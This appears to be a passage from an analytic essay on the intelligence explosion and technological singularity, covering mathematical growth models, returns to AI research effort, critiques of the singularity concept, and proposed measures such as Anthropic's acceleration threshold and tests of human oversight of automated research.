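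Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for growth to become infinite in a finite time. If round n lasts 24/n months (24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on), the rounds eventually become as short as you like, but their total length increases without limit. If each round doubles capability, the result is double-exponential growth again. When growth comes in rounds, a large range of plausible assumptions therefore makes it faster than exponential but never infinite, and Ord concludes that this is the default.

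By contrast, capability can reach infinity even when the gains are tiny. If the rounds keep halving in length but add only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to a starting level of 1, capability reaches infinity at month 48, because these fractions add up to infinity. But the sum grows so slowly that one nanosecond before then, after 56 rounds, capability is only about 5.6. Although this is a singularity by the mathematical definition, nobody living through those four years would notice an explosion. Ord's theorem gives an exact test for whether capability reaches infinity, but passing it doesn't mean that anything dramatic happens at a time people could observe.

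### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples of feedback loops, a generation takes decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, months for a better way to train a new model, and seconds for changes to the software that directs an existing model's work. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. A fixed model that repeatedly rewrites the software around it would probably soon run out of useful changes.

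A realistic floor today would be about 3 months. Chan and colleagues report that the training runs of leading models can take 3 months or more. They say developers could get around this by continuing to improve one model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but that it is unclear how far either can go.

At the floor, where rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential if each round multiplies capability by the same factor and linear if each adds the same amount. Ord considers the exponential case quite plausible and describes four phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When rounds reach the floor, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling, which might come from the limits of chips, training data or a particular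 kind of algorithm, and might be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

In the worked example, capability takes two years to double at first and three months once the rounds reach the floor, after which it rises sixteenfold every year. Growth this fast could be very dangerous even if it never reaches infinity. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of today's progress would pack a decade of development into each year.

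### What survives a change of scale

Some of these conclusions depend on how we measure capability. Taking the logarithm of a measure can change whether its growth is "faster than exponential", but it doesn't change the date at which the measure reaches infinity. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without bound whenever the other does, as a measure and its logarithm do.

Mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake, goes to infinity when the machine's success rate reaches 100 percent. Because the success rate itself stays finite, this infinity is only a coordinate singularity, like the one at the event horizon in Schwarzschild coordinates. Ord contrasts it with an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

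The same problem affects METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. It could go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, even if the system lacked abilities such as creativity or learning from experience. Ord points out that a "completed" singularity, in which a measure reaches infinity, is therefore possible in principle. It would also be much less important than the word suggests, and it probably wouldn't shorten the rounds, because the horizon doesn't measure how fast a system works.

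However, finding a scale without an infinity doesn't settle whether the infinity was only an artefact, because such a scale always exists. The formula 1 − 1/A, for example, turns any quantity that rises from 1 to infinity, even a count of people, into one that rises from 0 to 1. Physicists can settle the question for black holes because some measures of curvature have the same value in all coordinates. These stay finite at the horizon and grow without bound at the centre. Nobody has a comparable measure of intelligence. The nearest substitute in Ord's model is the number of completed rounds, which people could count without measuring intelligence, at least where rounds are clearly distinct.

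| Conclusion | If we take the logarithm of the measure | If we switch to a bounded measure, such as reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is faster than exponential | May change | May change |
| The measure reaches infinity on a certain date | Survives | Does not survive |
| Infinitely many rounds fit in before that date | Survives | Survives |

### Returns to research effort

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, avoid most of this by choosing a finite definition. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which is close to what Good meant by "explosive" in 1962. This definition is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how many years or months, or how to tell when a year's worth of progress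 has happened. They concede that defining an explosion precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work."

They estimate whether one could happen with a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = cA^(1 − β)E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. λ measures how much more labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so Chan and colleagues let E rise in proportion to A. The equation then becomes a power law with exponent 1 + λ − β.

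Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. If the returns are above 1, each improvement adds enough research labour to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next. If they are below 1, progress gradually fades.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates of the returns in three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), so in two of the three areas the true value could easily be below 1.

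Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate as follows:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the last.
3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvement, nine doublings take about 17 months.

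At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The same series reaches infinity after 19 months. Under this law, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so a tenfold speed-up comes when a tenth of the time is left, and a hundredfold speed-up would come less than a week before the end. Predicting the tenfold speed-up therefore means assuming that the law holds for nine-tenths of the 19 months, although nobody expects the infinity at the end.

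Chan and colleagues say that the equation breaks down before its solution reaches infinity, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They add that the returns must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The value of 1.40 for λ is also surprisingly high, meaning that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord and others who use this equation usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues list duplication among the obstacles to an explosion. With the same returns but λ lowered to 1, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The conclusion therefore depends only weakly on λ, but heavily on the returns being above 1.

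### Four frictions and the evidence about them

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time whoever performs them. The tenfold calculation accounts for diminishing returns but assumes no other bottleneck.

They also explain why the estimated returns may be too high. Researchers measured past progress while computing power was growing very quickly, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of computing power. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the returns might therefore be lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true returns could also be higher.

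According to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for compute bottlenecks would cut Ho and Whitfill's returns to about a third, bringing them below 1. The summary is weak evidence of what the two researchers concluded. Still, a third of even the highest central estimate would be only about 0.6, so a correction of this size would reverse the result in all three areas. Ho and Whitfill also propose experiments to test the main assumptions, according to the summary, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

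The disagreement about computing power is mainly about experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a useful experiment must always be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't run more experiments each year, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient software doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

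*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, using two versions of a model and data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues infer from it that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But they argue that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that better methods might extend this. They call the evidence mixed, which seems fair, because past data can't show how well future researchers will learn from small experiments.

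If labour can only partly replace computing power, there is a maximum speed-up even with unlimited labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which the maximum is about thirtyfold. We can see where such a number comes from with a simple version of the formula, in which K is computing power, L is labour and both start at 1:

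research output = (½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5)

Output is 1 at the start. As L goes to infinity, the second term vanishes and output rises towards (½)^(−5), which is 32. Extra labour can't take it higher unless K grows too, so adding researchers can't drive software progress to infinity in such a model. But a thirtyfold speed-up would compress a year of progress into twelve days. If it lasted for even a few months, it would easily count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition.

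### Tasks that machines cannot do

Most of these models treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this makes enough weak researchers equivalent to one brilliant one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

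Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks that all need doing. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of work AI does on them per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

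Capability and efficiency improvements each have their own returns to research effort, and the lower of the two returns determines the result. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In random draws from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of cases. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing measurements of this progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent mostly reflects how little researchers know. The model also omits limits on computing power for training and experiments, and including them could lower the figure.

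Tadepalli defines an explosion as acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people, and notes that in this model the conditions for an explosion also make progress infinite in finite time. This is because the model is a smooth power law in the long run. If each improvement took a fixed time to reach the research process, progress could keep accelerating forever without ever becoming infinite.

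The economy as a whole could also form a feedback loop, in which extra output pays for more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of the tasks in every sector could be enough for explosive growth. This low figure depends on the assumption that plentiful machine work can make up for slower growth in the tasks only people can do, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues regard bottlenecks as important, and with them growth would trail off unless companies automated new tasks quickly enough.

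Even without bottlenecks, an economy barely above the threshold could take many decades to approach infinity. In another illustrative calculation by Davidson and colleagues, assuming fully automated software research, it takes less than six years. We can therefore infer very little about when anything unusual would happen from the fact that growth is mathematically explosive.

### An uncertain date, or none

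In an October 2026 model, Li and colleagues start from the equation that Chan and colleagues use, but make progress arrive in separate improvements at random times. The better the software, the sooner the next improvement is likely to come. An infinity is still certain if the returns are above 1 and impossible if they are 1 or less, but the model gives a range of possible dates for it instead of a single date.

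| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity (months) | Middle 90 percent of outcomes (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 10 percent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They hold the initial pace of progress and the returns fixed, so the differences come only from the size of the steps. The waits for many small improvements average out, but when progress depends on a few large ones, a single unusually short or long wait can shift the date by years.

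The forecast does not become more accurate, relative to the time remaining, as the infinity approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, the typical error stays at about 37 percent of the expected time remaining, whether that is a year or a day. This is not a singularity in the prediction sense, because an observer who knows the model can always state the exact odds.

Uncertainty about the returns matters even more. Li and colleagues take one of the 90 percent ranges above, 0.73 to 2.09, and fit a simple distribution to it, which gives a 74 percent probability that the returns are above 1. If they are, the median wait for the infinity is about 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because returns only just above 1 lead to arbitrarily long waits. The singularity would then have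 no finite expected date, even if we were certain that one was coming.

The same paper contains a model in which the infinity disappears. Suppose better software takes a fixed time, such as 3 months, to reach the automated researchers. Their work over the next 3 months then depends on software from the previous 3 months, which has finite quality. So progress during this period is finite, and the same argument applies to every later period. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents an infinity whatever the returns, in both the smooth and the random versions of the model.

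With a delay of 3 months and returns of about 1.39, the smooth model instead produces double-exponential growth, in which the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. This is faster than the exponential growth in the worked example with a 3-month floor, because each period brings a larger gain than the last. The proof applies only if every improvement is delayed before it reaches the research process.

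Reserving a growing share of a company's AI workforce for other purposes, such as safety research, can also remove the infinity. If the share stays constant, the infinity only comes later. But if it rises to 47 percent when capability is ten times today's level and to 85 percent at a thousand times, and continues along the same curve, growth is only exponential.

### What measurements could show

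No set of measurements could confirm that growth was heading for infinity, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level, including those no machine has reached. Suppose the speed of progress were proportional to A² until capability was a million times today's, and proportional to A after that. Capability would never reach infinity, but no measurement made before the change could show this. Rising growth rates aren't proof either. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date.

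Generation times would be useful evidence, since an infinity requires them to shrink towards zero. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds of training take. If these times stopped falling at 3 months, outsiders would have good reason to expect no infinity for as long as they stayed there, whatever was happening to capability.

It is easier to tell whether progress is accelerating at all. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and must choose between steady exponential growth and one accelerating pattern, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. If each improvement adds 1 percent to capability, the observer needs to see 130 of them. If growth is accelerating, those 130 take between six and seven months on average, leaving about ten months before the pattern reaches infinity. If each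 improvement doubles capability, nine are enough, but they take more than 17 months and typically leave less than two months. Real observers would have to infer the improvements from model releases, experiments and incomplete company reports, so they would probably need longer.

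## The case for dropping the concept, and what would replace it

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument that people should stop using the concept of a technological singularity. Philosophers call this kind of position eliminativism. The author was attacking two claims: that a singularity is likely to happen soon, and that people should act deliberately to make sure it benefits them or at least does no harm. Anyone who believes these claims supposedly faces a trilemma, a choice among three bad options:

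- If the word is literal, the singularity is an artefact of equations, which shows up in theory but probably never in nature.
- If the word is a metaphor for dramatic technological change, the data underdetermine the hypothesis, which means that they fit a rival hypothesis just as well.
- If the word is neither literal nor metaphorical, it is nonsense, and the two claims are meaningless.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that one of the three descriptions is true. The charge of nonsense would lead directly to dropping the concept, but eliminativism needs a further step in the other two cases, because an artefact or an unproven hypothesis can still deserve a concept. Biologists, for example, keep the concept of life on other planets although the evidence leaves open whether there is any.

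The list of options also obscures the common case of a metaphor that has become a technical term. "Computer virus" began as a metaphor, but engineers now define it exactly, as a program that copies itself into other programs, so someone who uses the term is neither talking about biology nor speaking loosely. Chalmers's and Hanson's definitions of the singularity are similarly exact, so an objection to a loose use of the word may not apply to them.

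### The infinity over the drain

One of the paper's examples of a literal singularity is water turning above a drain. In a simple formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre. If it moves at 1 centimetre a second 20 centimetres from the centre, it moves at 10 centimetres a second 2 centimetres from the centre. At the centre, the formula gives an infinite speed.

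Water draining from a bath never moves infinitely fast, but it does speed up in the whirlpool roughly as the formula predicts, until friction and the funnel of air in the middle make the formula inaccurate. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the author draws. Nobody should expect a quantity to reach an infinite value, as Solomonoff and Ord had already said of their own models. But growth towards it may still be real and large, depending on how long the world follows the formula.

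The author accuses Chalmers of being half literal, because he concedes that physics forbids an infinite explosion but keeps the word "singularity" for a finite one. The author argues that Chalmers must either admit that the singularity will never come or treat the word as a metaphor and face the objection about data.

This is a fair complaint about the name, but Chalmers could drop the word "singularity" without weakening his argument. His conclusion is about machines that exceed human intelligence by a stated, finite amount, and he supports it with premises about how machines design machines, not with a curve fitted to past data.

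### What the data cannot decide

The author argues against the metaphorical reading mainly by citing the dispute over whether growth is exponential or logistic. The same historical milestones fit both curves. The author adds that logistic growth is a law of nature, since every species eventually meets the limits of its niche, and that exempting technology would be unjustified.

Underdetermination is a problem with the evidence, and it can arise only between hypotheses that make sense. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's. This fitted Copernicus's system, in which the Earth goes round the Sun. It fitted equally well with Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Astronomers understood both systems, so they could look for evidence that would decide between them.

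The law of logistic growth doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't specify how high the ceiling is, and a high enough ceiling would allow an intelligence explosion.

The author also suggests that the singularity hypothesis is probably false, citing the "slowdown hypothesis" of Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti (2012). Suppose researchers list the mental processes that general intelligence requires, score machines on each from 0 to 1, and add up the shortfalls. A machine that scores 0.9 on all ten known processes has a total shortfall of 1. If researchers then discover five more processes on which it scores 0, the shortfall rises to 6. Each discovery also creates new work on how the processes interact, so progress might slow down even as scores on the original list improve. The slowdown hypothesis could be true, but anyone who thinks it refutes the singularity hypothesis has accepted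 that the singularity hypothesis has a meaning.

The author finds it hard to imagine an equally influential argument for the singularity that doesn't extrapolate trends. But Good's argument, which the author quotes, doesn't extrapolate any. The author places it under the literal reading on the grounds that an explosion would run away to infinity, but Good's explosion was finite.

The objection does weaken the claim that an explosion is near. Good's argument contains no date, so that claim needs evidence about the pace of progress, and a curve that fits two incompatible futures is poor evidence of that pace.

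### The charge of nonsense

The author concludes that "singularity" is nonsense mostly by rejecting the other two readings. One could avoid this conclusion by giving the word a new sense, as Hanson did when he applied it to past changes such as the arrival of farming. The author compares this to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument" because he has decided that it does.

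Humpty Dumpty's fault is that he uses a word in a private sense before telling Alice what he means by it. Hanson, however, published his definition, so economists could test whether it applies. Scientists often redefine ordinary words. In physics, a porter who carries a suitcase along a level platform at a steady speed does no "work" on it, even though carrying it tires him.

But the author is right that redefining "singularity" has a drawback. Readers will probably think of infinity or superhuman machines, neither of which Hanson's definition requires. The author suggests that Hanson could have replaced the word with his own definition, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends," and lost very little.

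The last part of the case uses the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which says that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could show it to be false. The author concludes that claims about a nonsensical singularity are unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific. But Popper offered his test as a way to separate science from other kinds of thought, and explicitly not as a test of meaning. For example, everybody understands the claim "Somewhere in the universe there is a machine that designed its own successor", even though no search could refute it, since there would always be more places to look.

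Many claims about the singularity are falsifiable. Good's guess of 1978 for an ultraintelligent machine was wrong, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity may also be wrong. But a prediction that the singularity will come "soon," with no date and no description of what would count as one, is unfalsifiable because its supporters can always postpone it.

### A more modest eliminativism

The trilemma doesn't show that the concept is incoherent, but there is a better argument for dropping the word. Germund Hesslow argued in a 1993 article that medicine doesn't need a concept of disease. A doctor deciding whether to give growth hormone to a very short child needs to know the drug's effects, its risks and what the family wants. Once she knows this, asking whether shortness is a disease doesn't help her.

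A government deciding whether to regulate AI companies is in a similar position. It needs to know how fast systems are improving and whether people can still check them. If it has that information, it gains nothing by also asking whether a singularity has begun. Eliminativists of this kind don't deny that machines could greatly surpass people, and neither does the trilemma's author.

General words are useful when the things they group tend to occur together. "Measles" is a useful word because the fever, the rash and the virus occur together. A defender of "singularity" would need to show that fast growth, failed prediction and lost understanding do too. These three might occur together, since people have less time to study designs that arrive quickly. But we can't assume that they do, because Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to understand without any explosion in growth.

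### Keeping the concept as an idealisation

Some people keep the concept as an idealisation, a simplified description that is useful even though nothing fits it exactly. Sandberg and Ord give roughly this defence of growth models that reach infinity.

There is an encouraging parallel in physics, where the change that occurs when a piece of iron is heated to about 770°C and stops being a permanent magnet is described as a mathematical singularity. This description is strictly true only of an infinitely large piece of iron. With a finite number of atoms, the iron's properties change very steeply but smoothly, and physicists don't conclude from this that the change is an illusion.

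The idealisation works for iron because physicists can calculate how the change sharpens as the number of atoms grows. A small nail has more than 10²² atoms, so it behaves almost exactly as an infinite piece of iron would. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for technology. We don't know whether real growth would depart from the curve when machines were twice as capable as people or a billion times as capable, which would be very different events. As an idealisation, the singularity is coherent, but we can learn little from it until someone can estimate where the model fails.

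Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, defends the idea differently, as a "grounded prospect" that depends on a new kind of AI inspired by developmental biology. Erden argues that neural networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new, and that nobody can understand or modify their parts separately. On this view, our failure to understand machines is an obstacle to the singularity, whereas the comprehension sense defines the singularity as that failure. The obstacle may be smaller than Erden thought, because systems built from such networks have since begun to speed up AI research.

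### A weaker hypothesis

Others give up the extreme versions and keep a modest one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that philosophers have shown the most extreme scenarios to be highly improbable, but that AI systems which improve AI could still change within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

The trilemma has little force against this hypothesis, which involves no infinity and doesn't require any trend to continue indefinitely. The hypothesis also links the threshold to a purpose. A change matters for safety if, for example, last year's precautions no longer work, and engineers can test that. But "a short time" is still vague, since Chalmers accepted decades while Chan and colleagues mean months. A weaker hypothesis is also harder to refute, so its supporters need to say how much change they expect and by when.

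### A doubling of the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other about where the company's research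 is heading.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range, 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason.

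Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that the pace is about twice what it was earlier, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. If we apply that share to the logarithm of the speed-up, AI alone accounts for a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, with a range of about 1.2 to 2.4. Because that range includes 2, this evidence doesn't settle whether AI alone had doubled the pace by October.

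People can observe the scores but have to infer why they rose, because nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without AI to see how far its researchers would have got. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small survey in an earlier risk report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that AI is speeding up research but says it is "hard to say exactly how much," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

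The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period METR used for comparison. A supporter of the slowdown hypothesis could add that the index leaves out any mental processes researchers have not yet thought to test. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

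Despite these problems, the threshold is a clear improvement on "singularity." People who disagree about whether Anthropic has met it can say what data would change their minds. Setting it at exactly twice the old pace is arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which is still useful. Judging the threshold by future models is more worrying because, although it makes sense as a precaution, it turns a measurement into a forecast.

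We can't tell from a doubled pace of progress whether people understand the new systems. The faster pace would shorten how far ahead forecasters can see, but it wouldn't make prediction impossible. If they could previously foresee four years of progress at the old pace, and can still foresee the same amount, they would now see two calendar years ahead.

### Milestones with dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses events instead of rates. Its "automated coder" milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the time horizon he thought such a system would need, at an 80 percent success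 rate, from three years to one.

Researchers can measure time horizons, but they have to guess which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that perhaps no finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain repeatedly makes them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

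In November, after METR's assessment, the group turned to a more advanced milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher." This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give a range of dates:

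| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filter the group's main model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent, since most use data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Definitions like these can at least reveal when people discussing timelines have different milestones in mind, which he notes is often the case.

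Both milestones depend on what a company would prefer in a choice it will probably never face. Outsiders would have to infer the preference from evidence such as hiring and spending. The definitions are also less demanding than they sound. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 100 units of work a month without AI, its AI would produce 110 without engineers, and together they produce 1,000. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an automated coder, but it still needs its engineers because its output would fall to 110 without them. Reaching the milestone therefore doesn't mean that people have left the feedback loop. It also doesn't guarantee an explosion, which depends in part on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

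A company could reach either milestone while its staff still understood everything the machines did. The definitions don't require it to replace its researchers, though if it did, there might soon be nobody left with that understanding. As for unpredictability, the exercise assumes that people can forecast events up to the milestone, and the group's record on this is mixed. In August, even its most aggressive model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November at less than 4 percent.

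### How researchers speak about it

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

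The researchers used "singularity," "takeoff," "intelligence explosion" and "recursive improvement" in fairly similar ways. This is weak evidence that the concept is clear enough in practice, because the interviewers defined the key terms, including "intelligence explosion," when these first came up. The interviewers had also found some participants by searching for papers that used terms like these, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. We can therefore conclude little from the interviews about whether AI researchers in general share a concept.

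The definition of an intelligence explosion was slightly confused. It described AI that develops better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth," but growth is faster than exponential if each round is shorter than the last and brings at least the same percentage gain. Apparently none of this stopped the conversation, although two participants disliked the term "intelligence explosion."

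One researcher at a leading AI company defended the word "singularity" even though people mock it. The researcher thought of it as an event horizon, unable to picture a world in which people had built something that improved itself so quickly. This is Vinge's prediction sense, which neither a doubled pace nor an automated coder captures. Yet the same researcher could describe how we might get there. A model becomes very good at coding, needs a little more work to become good at AI research, and then surpasses people at it.

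Most of the others described a similar path. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages: AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. An observer inside a company could tell these stages apart by recording who does what. But 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use or for governments, so secrecy might prevent the public from seeing the last stage arrive, even if insiders understood it well.

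### Measuring lost understanding and failed prediction

Pistillo and colleagues' "complete handoff" is the replacement closest to the comprehension sense. A company reaches it when AI agents develop their successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorisation. Auditors could check this from the company's procedures, without guessing what the company would prefer. In late 2026 people still set the broad direction of research and made the most important decisions.

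But a manager can have the authority to approve training runs every week without being able to judge whether they are a good idea. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among those that AI agents submit for major decisions, and recording how many of the flawed ones people reject. American airports test baggage inspectors in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their screens. If the rejection rate fell and extra time and training didn't restore it, that would be good evidence that people had lost their understanding of the decisions.

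Forecasters could test whether prediction is failing by recording what they expect one month, six months and two years ahead, and later checking whether they were more accurate than simple guesses based on past trends. If the two-year forecasts stopped beating those guesses first, then the six-month forecasts, then the one-month ones, the period over which people can make useful forecasts would be shrinking towards zero, as the stricter version of Vinge's idea requires. One missed forecast, like the AI Futures Project's in November, is far too little to show this.
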